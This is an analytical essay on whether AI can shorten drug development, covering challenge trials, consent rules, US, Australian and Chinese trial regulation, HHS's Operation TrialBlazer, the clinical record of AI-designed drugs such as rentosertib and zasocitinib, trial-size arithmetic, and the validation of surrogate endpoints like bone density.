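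Regulators sometimes accept challenge studies as the main evidence that a vaccine works. In 2016 the FDA approved Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine, based largely on a challenge study with 197 volunteers. But its maker also had safety data from more than 3,000 people who had taken it.

Human challenge trials began too late to help develop the first COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers led by Imperial College London infected their first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. They gave the virus to 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29, kept them in quarantine for at least two weeks and planned to follow them for a year. Two turned out to have been infected before. Of the other 34, 18 became infected. None became seriously ill, though most of the 18 lost some of their sense of smell for a time. The study's first purpose was to find a dose that reliably caused infection, so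 it did not test a vaccine.

Volunteers can consent to some risk, but researchers who deliberately make them ill need good reason to expect that the illness will be mild or that they can cure it. This usually restricts the studies to young, healthy adults, who may respond differently from the frail patients most in need of protection. Giving volunteers cancer or Alzheimer's disease would be unethical, and the diseases would take too long to develop for the studies to be useful.

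### Enrolling patients before they consent

In some emergencies, research is difficult because patients can't consent. A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, and the nearest relative may be hours away. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, allows researchers to enrol such patients if the research can't wait. As soon as possible, the researchers ask the patient or a relative for permission to continue, though ethics committees sometimes waive consent altogether.

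*Research without prior consent procedure and intervention effect on mortality* (Hariri, Louie and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 critical-care trials that enrolled patients without prior consent to 264 that obtained consent first. The median trial without prior consent recruited 9.6 patients a month, compared with 4.5 for the median trial with it. Patients enrolled without prior consent also entered the trial 3 hours after becoming eligible instead of 11, though only 41% of the trials reported this delay.

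The consent rule may not have caused the difference in recruitment. Of the trials without prior consent, 80% took place in more than one hospital, compared with 43% of the others. The trials without prior consent were also newer, larger and far more likely to study cardiac arrest. Hariri and colleagues found that they recruited fewer patients per hospital, 0.8 a month against 1.4, although this difference could be due to chance. The simplest explanation for much of the overall gap is that bigger trials had more hospitals.

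Consent rules may still matter. A septic shock trial went from recruiting 4 patients a month to 10 after its organisers stopped requiring consent in advance. This comparison is better because the trial and the disease stayed the same, but recruitment can also improve as staff gain experience.

Even if the whole effect were real, it would apply only to research on patients too ill to decide whether to take part. Enrolling patients in this way can also leave them unaware that they were in a trial, as was the case for 59% of the former intensive-care patients enrolled this way in another study that Hariri and colleagues cite.

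### The United States, Australia and China

Most drugs are tested on people who can consent, and the most important rules for those trials apply before the first dose. In the United States, a developer must send the FDA an investigational new drug (IND) application, and an ethics committee must approve the trial. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the organisers have notified the regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the scientific review. Teslo wants a similar system in the United States and estimates, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian sites can start giving drugs about twice as fast.

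*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives more detailed figures, though they measure different things.

| Country | Approval before an early trial | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA has 30 days to object; ethics committee approves | 380 days on average from asking for an FDA meeting to applying; then up to 13 months for ethics approval, contracts and other steps |
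| Australia | Ethics committee approves; organisers notify the regulator | Under 70 days from final protocol to start |
| China | Regulator and ethics committee approve; some trials led by doctors have looser rules | Companies must commit to starting within 12 weeks |

The Australian figure comes from a white paper by Novotech, a company that sells trial services there. The Chinese figure is a commitment, and companies may take longer. The American 380 days start much earlier, when the developer may still be doing animal studies and working out how to make the drug. Developers in Australia must also do much of that work, so regulation doesn't explain the whole difference between 70 and 380 days.

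HHS also reports that getting from early discovery to a trial application is 50% to 70% faster in China than in the rest of the world. Most of this work happens before anyone asks for permission to test the drug on people, so differences in trial rules can explain only part of the difference in speed. China also allows doctors to start some trials of cell and gene therapies with less oversight. HHS acknowledges that this involves tradeoffs in quality control.

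Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for biological medicines, writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that Phase 1 trials take nine months in China but may take up to two years in the United States. This seems to compare slow American trials with typical Chinese ones. In the baseline programme, Phase 2 begins 16.6 months after Phase 1. Cutting that to nine months would save 7.6 months and make the whole programme 1.07 times as fast.

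The formal FDA review is a small part of the American delay. Its 30 days are comparable to the wait in China and Australia, according to HHS, and most of the delay comes from preparing the application and then from ethics approval, contracts and budgets. Australia also gives small companies a generous tax refund on research spending, which attracts trials regardless of how quickly it approves them.

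### Operation TrialBlazer

HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026 to bring early trials back to the United States. Pagliarulo and DiAngelo point out in *Making sense of Operation TrialBlazer* that many of the operation's FDA policies were already under way.

The biggest claimed saving comes from telling companies what they don't need to submit. The FDA believes companies can save 6 to 12 months by providing only the manufacturing data that a Phase 1 trial requires, according to HHS, which cites no study for the figure. Some companies, for example, send more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, when the FDA only needs enough to cover the length of the trial. Others work out their full commercial manufacturing process before they have tested the drug on anyone. If every programme saved 6 to 12 months, the baseline would become 1.05 to 1.11 times as fast.

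HHS also plans to drop some animal tests where they add little, and the FDA is considering a rule that would give a trial run at many hospitals a single ethics review. In September, HHS added SURPASS, its programme of AI-assisted adaptive trials.

The FDA took applications for another part of the plan, the Expedited IND Pilot, from 15 September to 30 October 2026. Universities, hospitals and contract research companies will help developers prepare their IND applications, and the FDA will review each piece as it is ready. The aim is to find problems before the 30-day review, because problems found during that review can lead the FDA to put a trial on hold. The FDA also wants to shorten the time from the start of preparation to the first human trial. It is too early for results, but RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports plenty of interest.

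Industry groups worry that the extra experts could slow the process. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's warning that the FDA may have to review both the partner's advice and the underlying data. Another group fears that the pilot will favour large companies that already have ties to research institutions.

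Other critics think companies cause most of the delays. Francisco Beca told PharmaVoice that the worst delays are "self-inflicted by the industry" through poor trial design, and that arguments inside a company about which patients to include can use up any time saved at the FDA. Beca is chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which sells AI for planning trials, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. But HHS cites research that gives him some support, in which 45% of changes to trial plans were somewhat or completely avoidable.

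The law firm Cooley takes nearly the opposite view in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), arguing that "no amount of AI-driven efficiency" within the FDA's existing framework can remove a gap rooted in the regulatory process. This seems too strong, because an AI system could give better advice to a company that gathers unnecessary data after misunderstanding the FDA's guidance, without any change in the rules. However, Mikhail writes that companies often send too much data because they fear a hold. They will probably keep doing so until they trust the FDA to accept less.

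The FDA is also trying to speed up the final review. BioSpace's *HHS Debuts Unprecedented Initiative to Restore American Leadership in Clinical Trials* describes a voucher programme that aims to cut it from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that match national priorities. Seven drugs had successfully gone through the programme by June 2026. If every drug got such a review and also saved 6 to 12 months before Phase 1, the baseline programme would be 1.14 to 1.24 times as fast. The FDA would need many more reviewers, or much better tools, to review every drug this quickly.

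### What the checks protect against

Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre in 2025, called the voucher programme's emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and said it should aim for efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). There are good reasons to be careful about removing even slow checks.

Regulators find problems when they review trials before they start. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA found that the agency had put on hold 8.9% of the 1,410 new INDs in one year. Many of those trials might have harmed nobody, but FDA reviewers can see confidential results from other companies' similar drugs. A hospital ethics committee may not know that a related drug damaged people's livers a year earlier.

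The best-known disaster in an early trial happened in London in March 2006. Researchers gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, within minutes of one another. The dose was one five-hundredth of one that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six soon had a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care for failing organs. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

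The British regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial, so prior review did not guarantee safety. The animal tests didn't either, because the relevant immune cells in monkeys differ from those in people. Scientists later reproduced the reaction with human cells in the laboratory, which supports the FDA's plan to replace some animal tests with better methods. But experts who investigated the disaster also recommended giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next. If the researchers had done that, five of the men would probably have escaped injury. The wait takes days at most, but it only works if someone observes the drug's effects in a person.

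Lowering the standard of evidence can also do harm. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19 without a large randomised trial. It withdrew the authorisation in June, soon after the RECOVERY trial found no benefit.

Manufacturing checks matter more as production grows. In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of the announcement that it had worked in a large trial. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. They caused about 40,000 cases of polio. Most were mild, but about 200 people were paralysed and ten died. Cutter had found live virus in other batches during production, and the rules didn't require it to report batches it had thrown away. AI could check those records very quickly, because the evidence already existed and only had to be read.

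## AI-designed drugs: whether better candidates make trials shorter

Amodei's argument depends more on better drugs than on faster recruitment, adaptive designs or looser rules, which speed up the testing of whatever drug a company already has. If AI designs drugs that work much better than today's, fewer will fail, and researchers will need fewer patients to show that each one works. Companies have been testing AI-designed drugs on people for several years, which has produced some evidence about how often they fail but much less about whether they work better than other drugs.

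### The record in late 2026

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). These three are among the closest to approval.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Phase 3 finished; FDA reviewing | FDA decision, March 2027 |
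| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, begun in January 2026 | Results, late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 trial of 320 people, begun in September 2026 | Results, October 2029 |

pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects the zasocitinib decision in mid-March. Approval would be weak evidence about what AI can do now. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. In an interview with PharmaVoice, its head of research declined to call a compound from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". Chemists also already knew the target, a protein called TYK2, and another drug that blocks it has been on sale since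 2022.

This uncertainty about the label makes AI-designed drugs hard to count. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, from the consultancy BCG, found that 75 had entered human testing since 2015. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 67 of these were still in trials in 2023, mostly in Phase 1 and Phase 2. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug developers, says this was about 1% of all drugs in human testing. The number has probably grown a lot since. Insilico Medicine (2026) alone reports that it has permission to begin human testing of 13 candidates.

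### Success rates and failures

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the 2024 analysis. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs succeeded (88%), compared with a baseline of 60% for all drugs. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded (40%), compared with a baseline of 36%.

The Phase 1 result looks better than average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, which includes the usual success rate of about 70%, according to the FDA's guide for the public. The interval for Phase 2 runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have doubled the usual success rate or cut it by more than half.

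Jayatunga and colleagues also used a broad definition, counting old drugs that AI had matched to a new disease and compounds aimed at a target that AI had picked. An old drug has usually been through safety tests already, so it's likely to pass Phase 1 whether or not AI chose it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a similar objection from Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

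*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI might help in Phase 1 and not in Phase 2 because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. This explanation is sensible, but ten drugs are too few to establish that AI helps in one phase and not the other.

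Several of the best-known drugs found or designed with AI have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, had limited efficacy, and that BenevolentAI's lead drug did not work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an ALS drug Verge Genomics found using AI never got past an early trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules tested in people, had a good safety record in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it. AI-designed molecules can also be dangerous. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients.

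### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI than zasocitinib because AI chose both the target and the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software ranked a protein called TNIK as the best target, and a generative model then proposed molecules to block it.

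*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico's researchers took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests. The first human test came about 30 months after the project started, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the company's team on Springer Nature Communities. Insilico Medicine (2025) reports that its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. That would save between one and three years per drug.

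How much time rentosertib saved depends heavily on the comparison. Discovery and animal testing take 31.2 months in the baseline programme, so rentosertib's 30 months is hardly an improvement. Other estimates put the time before human testing at four years, so by that measure rentosertib would have saved 18 months.

In the Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, researchers at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Diarrhoea and abnormal liver function were the most common problems, each in 14.8% of patients, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial. Both went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

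The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath, which falls as IPF gets worse. In the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 mL, but a rough interval calculated from these figures runs from −10 to 250 mL, so the drug may have had no effect on lung function.

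Another reason to be careful is that GEN reports no meaningful improvement in the lowest-dose group or in patients who took 30 mg twice a day, the same daily total as the 60 mg group. Two patients' readings also changed by more than 600 mL before treatment began, five times the apparent benefit. Xu Zuojun, who led the trial, has said the groups were small and larger studies need to confirm the findings.

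The Phase 3 trial will follow patients for 52 weeks instead of 12. If the true difference were 119 mL, or about 0.6 standard deviations, 40 people per group would be enough to detect it. Insilico plans to enrol 320 people in total. The larger number is prudent because the best of three small groups probably did well partly by luck, and a larger trial will provide more safety data.

AI hasn't made human testing of rentosertib unusually fast. The last Phase 2a patient finished in August 2024, and the first Phase 3 patient started treatment 25 months later, a longer gap than Phase 2a took. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, but the main results aren't due until October 2029, a month after the three-year mark. Human testing began in late 2021, so approval in 2030 would mean more than eight years of testing and review, about the same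 as the median for other drugs.

### How much a stronger drug would help

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI will produce drugs with larger effects and fewer side effects, which would allow smaller and cheaper trials and qualify more drugs for accelerated approval. Drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, which he attributes partly to regulators assuming that most drugs don't work and many aren't safe. He also expects AI to produce so many candidates that, without reform, they "will simply jam or overload this system".

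The arithmetic of trial size supports the first part of this argument, because a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many participants. A trial that counts events such as heart attacks needs about 630 events for 80% power if the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, but only about 65 if it halves the risk. Suppose 10,000 people join at once and 2% of those on placebo have a heart attack each year. The trial would take three and a half years for the weaker drug and about five months for the stronger one.

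The gain is smaller for an average trial that follows each participant for a set time. Recruitment takes 508 days in Phase 3, so recruiting a quarter as many participants at the same rate would take 381 fewer days. If Phase 2 shrank by the same proportion, the baseline programme would be about 14 months shorter, or 1.13 times as fast.

Stronger drugs would also ease the bottleneck that Amodei predicts. If companies tested ten times as many drugs but each trial needed a quarter as many patients, they would need 2.5 times as many patients in all, rather than ten times as many.

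Nobody has yet shown that AI-designed drugs have larger effects than other drugs. A better molecule can act on its target more completely and with fewer side effects. But if the target plays only a small part in the disease, even a perfect molecule will have a small effect.

### Safety and long-term use

Zasocitinib has the kind of large effect Amodei has in mind. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. About ten people per group would be enough to detect a difference that large, but RTTNews reports that one of the trials enrolled 1,108.

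Part of the reason is that Takeda also compared zasocitinib with apremilast, an older pill. The difference between two drugs that both work is usually smaller than the difference between a drug and a placebo. As treatments improve, companies will have to beat better competitors, which will reduce some of the advantage of stronger drugs.

Testing whether a drug is safe also takes many more people than testing whether it works. Takeda reports serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib by week 16, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and less than 1% on placebo. Some of these events would have happened without any drug. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 3.0% from one of 1.5%, researchers need about 1,500 people in each group, roughly 150 times as many as they need to show that zasocitinib clears skin.

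The table compares what researchers need for a weaker and a stronger drug.

| What researchers want to know | Weaker drug | Stronger drug |
|---|---|---|
| Does it improve the average result? | 784 people (effect of 0.2 standard deviations) | 196 people (0.4) |
| Does it prevent events? | 630 events (risk cut by a fifth) | 65 events (risk halved) |
| Does it double a 1.5% rate of serious harm? | About 3,000 people | About 3,000 people |
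| Does it cause a harm that affects one person in 1,000? | About 3,000 people on the drug to see a single case | The same |
| Does the benefit last for two years? | Two years | Two years |

Under a 1994 ICH guideline, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken a drug before it is approved for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. That total includes 300 to 600 people treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. Following the guideline makes the one-year programme that Amodei imagined in 2024 impossible for these drugs, because a company must wait a full year after the hundredth person starts treatment.

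Regulators accept less evidence for drugs that treat deadly diseases with few treatments. This is one reason the lung cancer drug osimertinib took only 984 days from first human test to approval. A cancer drug with a dramatic effect could probably be approved even faster, and doctors would look for rarer harms after approval.

### Osteoporosis as a test case

Teslo uses osteoporosis to argue that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials usually succeed, but they are very large and slow and cost $500 million to $1 billion each. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage testing. If Teslo is right, AI will bring more new treatments for diseases with quick endpoints than for diseases with slow ones, even if it designs equally good drugs for both.

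A drug can be very likely to work without working very well. Amodei's argument is about large effects, so a high success rate doesn't refute it.

But osteoporosis also has drugs with large effects. In a trial of denosumab published in 2009, researchers followed 7,868 women for three years. New spine fractures occurred in 7.2% of the women on placebo and 2.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about two-thirds. A trial with about 600 women could have detected that. Hip fractures, which are more dangerous but much rarer, fell only from 1.2% to 0.7%. The researchers would have needed about 12,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

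A strong enough drug would still make trials much smaller or shorter. If it prevented 90% of hip fractures, researchers could detect the benefit with about 1,800 women in three years, or with 12,000 women in about five months. A larger effect improves both the chance of success and the speed of the trial, so Teslo's two variables are less separate than they sound.

The five-month trial would reveal very little about long-term safety. In 2012 an independent committee recommended ending a Merck trial of the osteoporosis drug odanacatib early because the drug was preventing so many fractures. Merck kept following the roughly 16,000 women in the trial, found that the drug increased the risk of stroke, and abandoned it in 2016. A smaller trial could easily have missed this risk and led to approval. If 2% of people on placebo have a stroke during a trial, researchers need about 8,000 people per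 group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third increase.

Other harms take too long to appear in any normal trial. Bisphosphonates, the most common osteoporosis drugs, can cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Richard Dell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that these affect about 2 in 100,000 patients a year during the first two years of treatment, but more than 100 in 100,000 after eight years. The FDA approved the first widely used drug of this kind for osteoporosis in 1995 and warned about the fractures in 2010. Bisphosphonates prevent far more fractures than they cause, so delaying them for 15 years would have been a bad idea. Regulators have to choose how long to wait, and they can reasonably accept more uncertainty about harm when a drug is more effective.

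### Learning from early trials

Teslo also replies that to design better drugs, AI needs more data from patients so that it can predict reliably what will work in them. Most AI systems for drug design learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. Much of the patient data has to come from small early trials. A system that learns from human results can't improve faster than those results arrive, so Teslo wants to make early trials quicker and more common.

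In the rentosertib trial, researchers measured proteins in patients' blood and found that one involved in making scar tissue fell most in the 60 mg group. Lung function tended to be better in patients whose levels of the protein fell further. If larger trials confirm these findings, which researchers could not have got from mice, the protein could help them choose patients or doses.

Each round of learning takes a long time, though. Rentosertib took 30 months to reach people and almost three more years to finish Phase 2a. At that pace, a team that had to wait for each result before designing the next drug would complete fewer than two rounds in a decade. If AI cut the time before human testing to zero, the team would complete three or four.

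Amodei could reply that sufficiently capable AI will learn much more from existing data. Companies hold results from thousands of past trials, and most of those results have never been pooled. This might greatly reduce the number of rounds. However, old trials can't show how people respond to a target that no drug has ever acted on.

Greater confidence in a drug can also shorten its programme without changing the trials themselves. If only a fifth of drugs failed Phase 2, instead of about two-thirds, many companies could afford to start Phase 3 early, as Moderna did with government money. Starting it halfway through the usual wait would save about 14 months in the baseline programme, as much as doubling the drug's effect would. But researchers would have less time to learn from Phase 2, and more patients would take drugs that turned out not to work.

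### Fewer failures for each approval

Better drugs could save the most time by failing less often. The table compares how long one successful drug takes with the average time a team needs to get an approval if it tests candidates one after another. It uses the baseline programme and the same assumptions as before, including that a failed stage takes as long as a successful one.

| Scenario | Candidates per approval | Years for one successful drug | Years per approval, one candidate at a time |
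|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 9.8 | 58 |
| Instant discovery and animal testing | 12 | 7.2 | 27 |
| Phase 1 and 2 success as in the 2024 count of AI-designed drugs | 7 | 9.8 | 41 |
| Phase 2 success doubled to 72% | 6 | 9.8 | 31 |
| Every candidate succeeds | 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

If every candidate succeeded, the team would get its approved drug almost six times as fast, although each trial would take just as long. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would bring much of that gain, but AI-designed drugs have not yet done clearly better than others in Phase 2. ProMarket reports that BCG also expects only a modest overall benefit from the success rates so far, assuming AI-designed drugs do as well as others in Phase 3.

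How much of this gain patients would see depends on whether researchers test candidates at the same time or one after another. A company that starts 12 candidates at once gets about one approved drug after 9.8 years. If Phase 2 success doubled, it would get about two, but no sooner. Patients would get a first treatment sooner mainly in diseases, possibly including Alzheimer's, where researchers need to learn from one failure before they know what to try next.

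Fewer failures would also lower a company's cost per approved drug. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan argues that the main problem is the cost of testing drugs, since researchers rarely lack ideas for them. About 95% of cancer drugs fail in human testing, and he would count a fall to 70% as success. A company would then need between three and four candidates for each approval instead of 20. Mahajan has a stake in the idea because he works for Noetik, a start-up that tries to reduce failures by using AI to predict which patients will respond to a drug. He acknowledges that it isn't obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

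## Surrogate endpoints and simulated patients

Even if every drug worked, each trial would still take as long as its endpoint requires. Researchers can shorten the wait only by predicting the outcome from something they can measure sooner, or by replacing some participants with predictions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists toxicity tests, dose selection, control groups and surrogate endpoints among the areas where AI may soon replace slow experiments. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, sensibly propose that developers should at least test predictive models against what happened to real patients, not just against other models.

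### How researchers validate a surrogate

A measurement can predict who will fall ill and still be a bad surrogate. People with nicotine-stained fingers get more lung cancer, but cleaning their fingers wouldn't protect them. A good surrogate has to change when a treatment works, and by an amount that matches the benefit. Researchers can check this only with trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

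Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, did this for osteoporosis using 22 placebo-controlled trials with about 122,000 participants. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip bone density rose with the drug than with placebo and how much the drug reduced fractures, then fitted a line relating the two across trials. The change in bone density after 24 months explained 73% of the variation between trials in how well drugs prevented spine fractures. The change after 12 months explained only 59%, so measuring earlier saves time but gives a less reliable prediction.

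The line also shows that if a drug raises hip density by at least 2.04 percentage points more than placebo over 24 months, researchers can be fairly confident that it prevents fractures that cause symptoms. Suppose a new drug's true advantage is 3 points and people's changes in density have a standard deviation of 4 points. To show that the advantage is above 2.04 points, researchers have to detect a difference of 0.96 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. That takes about 540 people, compared with at least 10,000 in a typical trial that counts fractures.

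Each trial adds one point to the graph, however many people it enrolled. Only 14 of the trials had 24-month data on spine fractures. They included more than 70,000 people, but the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure runs from 33% to 84%.

### Surrogates that worked and surrogates that failed

Blood pressure is probably the most successful surrogate. By 1993, companies only had to show that a new blood pressure drug lowered blood pressure (Ellenberg, *Surrogate endpoints*). *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which heart disease, strokes and deaths fell in proportion to the reduction in blood pressure. It also describes a trial that measured blood pressure after two months, when waiting for strokes would have taken years.

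The best-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

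Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%, but in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to effects on blood pressure, hormones and salts that were unrelated to cholesterol. Measuring a surrogate such as HDL can't reveal harm that a drug causes in other ways.

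The latest disappointment is pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials* (2026) notes that human genetic evidence had long supported the idea that the particle causes heart disease. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% in a seven-year trial of more than 8,300 people but made no difference to how soon they had heart attacks, strokes or other major events. Patients did no worse, but a company relying on the surrogate would have sold them an expensive drug that didn't help.

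Surrogates also tend to make drugs look better than they are. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimated the benefit by 46%, though the confidence interval extends down to 5%.

The FDA often accepts surrogates without strong validation. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates to approve cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of these, the FDA was using the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, and its link with survival was often weak or absent. Cancer trials therefore already save much of the time that surrogates could save, but they leave more uncertainty about whether the drugs help people live longer.

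### Twelve years to qualify bone density

*Proxy Praxis*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes how a group of academics called SABRE worked from 2013 to December 2025 to get the FDA to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint. Qualification lets any company use it for the approved purpose without negotiating separately. The process took that long even though bone density should have been one of the easiest surrogates to validate, since doctors have measured it since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it.

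The FDA had good reason to be cautious. Fluoride raises bone density, which once made it a promising treatment for osteoporosis, but it also makes bone more brittle. In a 1990 trial of 202 women, it raised density in the spine by about 35% without reducing spine fractures, and women taking it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere. IFP argues that fluoride is a special case because it changes the chemistry of bone, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break it down.

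SABRE spent its first five years mostly collecting data. Companies had merged or sold the rights to their drugs, so the researchers had to find out who owned each dataset and then negotiate for it. They eventually analysed 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. The FDA process took another seven years, from a first letter in 2018 to the decision. SABRE's leaders did the work alongside their ordinary jobs, on a total budget of about $2 million, less than 1% of the cost of a typical fracture trial.

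AI could have sped up much of this work by searching for datasets, converting them to a common format, drafting agreements, running the analysis and answering the FDA's questions, but it couldn't have made a company's lawyers sign the agreements. One of SABRE's leaders told IFP that hiring more staff would have sped up the work, so more money might have helped just as much as AI.

The new endpoint will save future trials a useful but limited amount of time. According to the FDA (2025), trials that count fractures can take two to five years, while the new endpoint is the change in hip density after 24 months. RTTNews' *Entera Bio Gains FDA Alignment For 12-Month Phase 3 Study Of EB613* reports that one company has FDA support for a 12-month trial. The largest saving may be in the number of participants needed, which could make it possible for small companies to test osteoporosis drugs.

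*Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* points out that the evidence is about averages in trials. It doesn't establish that a patient whose bone density rises will avoid a fracture. Bone density also doesn't predict harms other than fractures. In the analysis by Vilaca and colleagues, it correctly predicted that odanacatib would prevent fractures, but Merck abandoned the drug because of strokes.

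### Why a new surrogate needs completed trials

SABRE could use old data because companies had spent decades running trials of osteoporosis drugs, many of which worked. For most new surrogates, no such trials exist. Amodei thinks surrogates are particularly important for ageing and for diseases such as Alzheimer's, but they are hardest to validate there. Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge* cites a study of 235 Alzheimer's drug candidates tested between 1995 and 2021, 95% of which failed to win approval. If hardly any drug has slowed a disease, researchers can't find out which early measurement changes when a drug slows it.

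AI might quickly find a protein in the blood that predicts decline years in advance. Researchers would still have to run trials of drugs that change the protein, and wait to see whether the patients who took them declined more slowly. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, calls this circular, because the data for validating faster endpoints have to come from trials that run at today's speed. The delay applies mainly to the first few successful drugs, though. Once their trials had validated the protein, trials of later drugs could use it as an endpoint and avoid most of the wait.

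### Adjusting for a forecast

Prediction can also reduce the number of people an ordinary randomised trial needs. If a model can forecast, before treatment starts, some of the differences in participants' outcomes, researchers can subtract those differences and estimate the drug's effect more precisely.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, s the standard deviation of the forecasts, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the two. If researchers subtract b times the forecast from each person's outcome, the variance of what remains is

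σ² − 2bρσs + b²s²

The variance is smallest when b = ρσ/s, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so it is also multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of participants by 25%, so a trial that needed 392 people per group needs 294. The reduction is only 9% at a correlation of 0.3, and 49% at 0.7.

The method is fairly safe because the trial still assigns the drug at random, so the two groups have similar forecasts on average. With a bad model, the trial needs more participants than it would with a good one, but a useless drug doesn't look effective as a result.

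Regulators have largely accepted this method. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a version developed by the AI company Unlearn for Phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcome is a quantity, such as a memory score. The FDA's 2023 guidance lets companies adjust for pre-treatment information that predicts the outcome, as long as they specify the method in advance. The guidance covers adjustment in general, and statisticians have long adjusted for factors such as age and initial disease severity.

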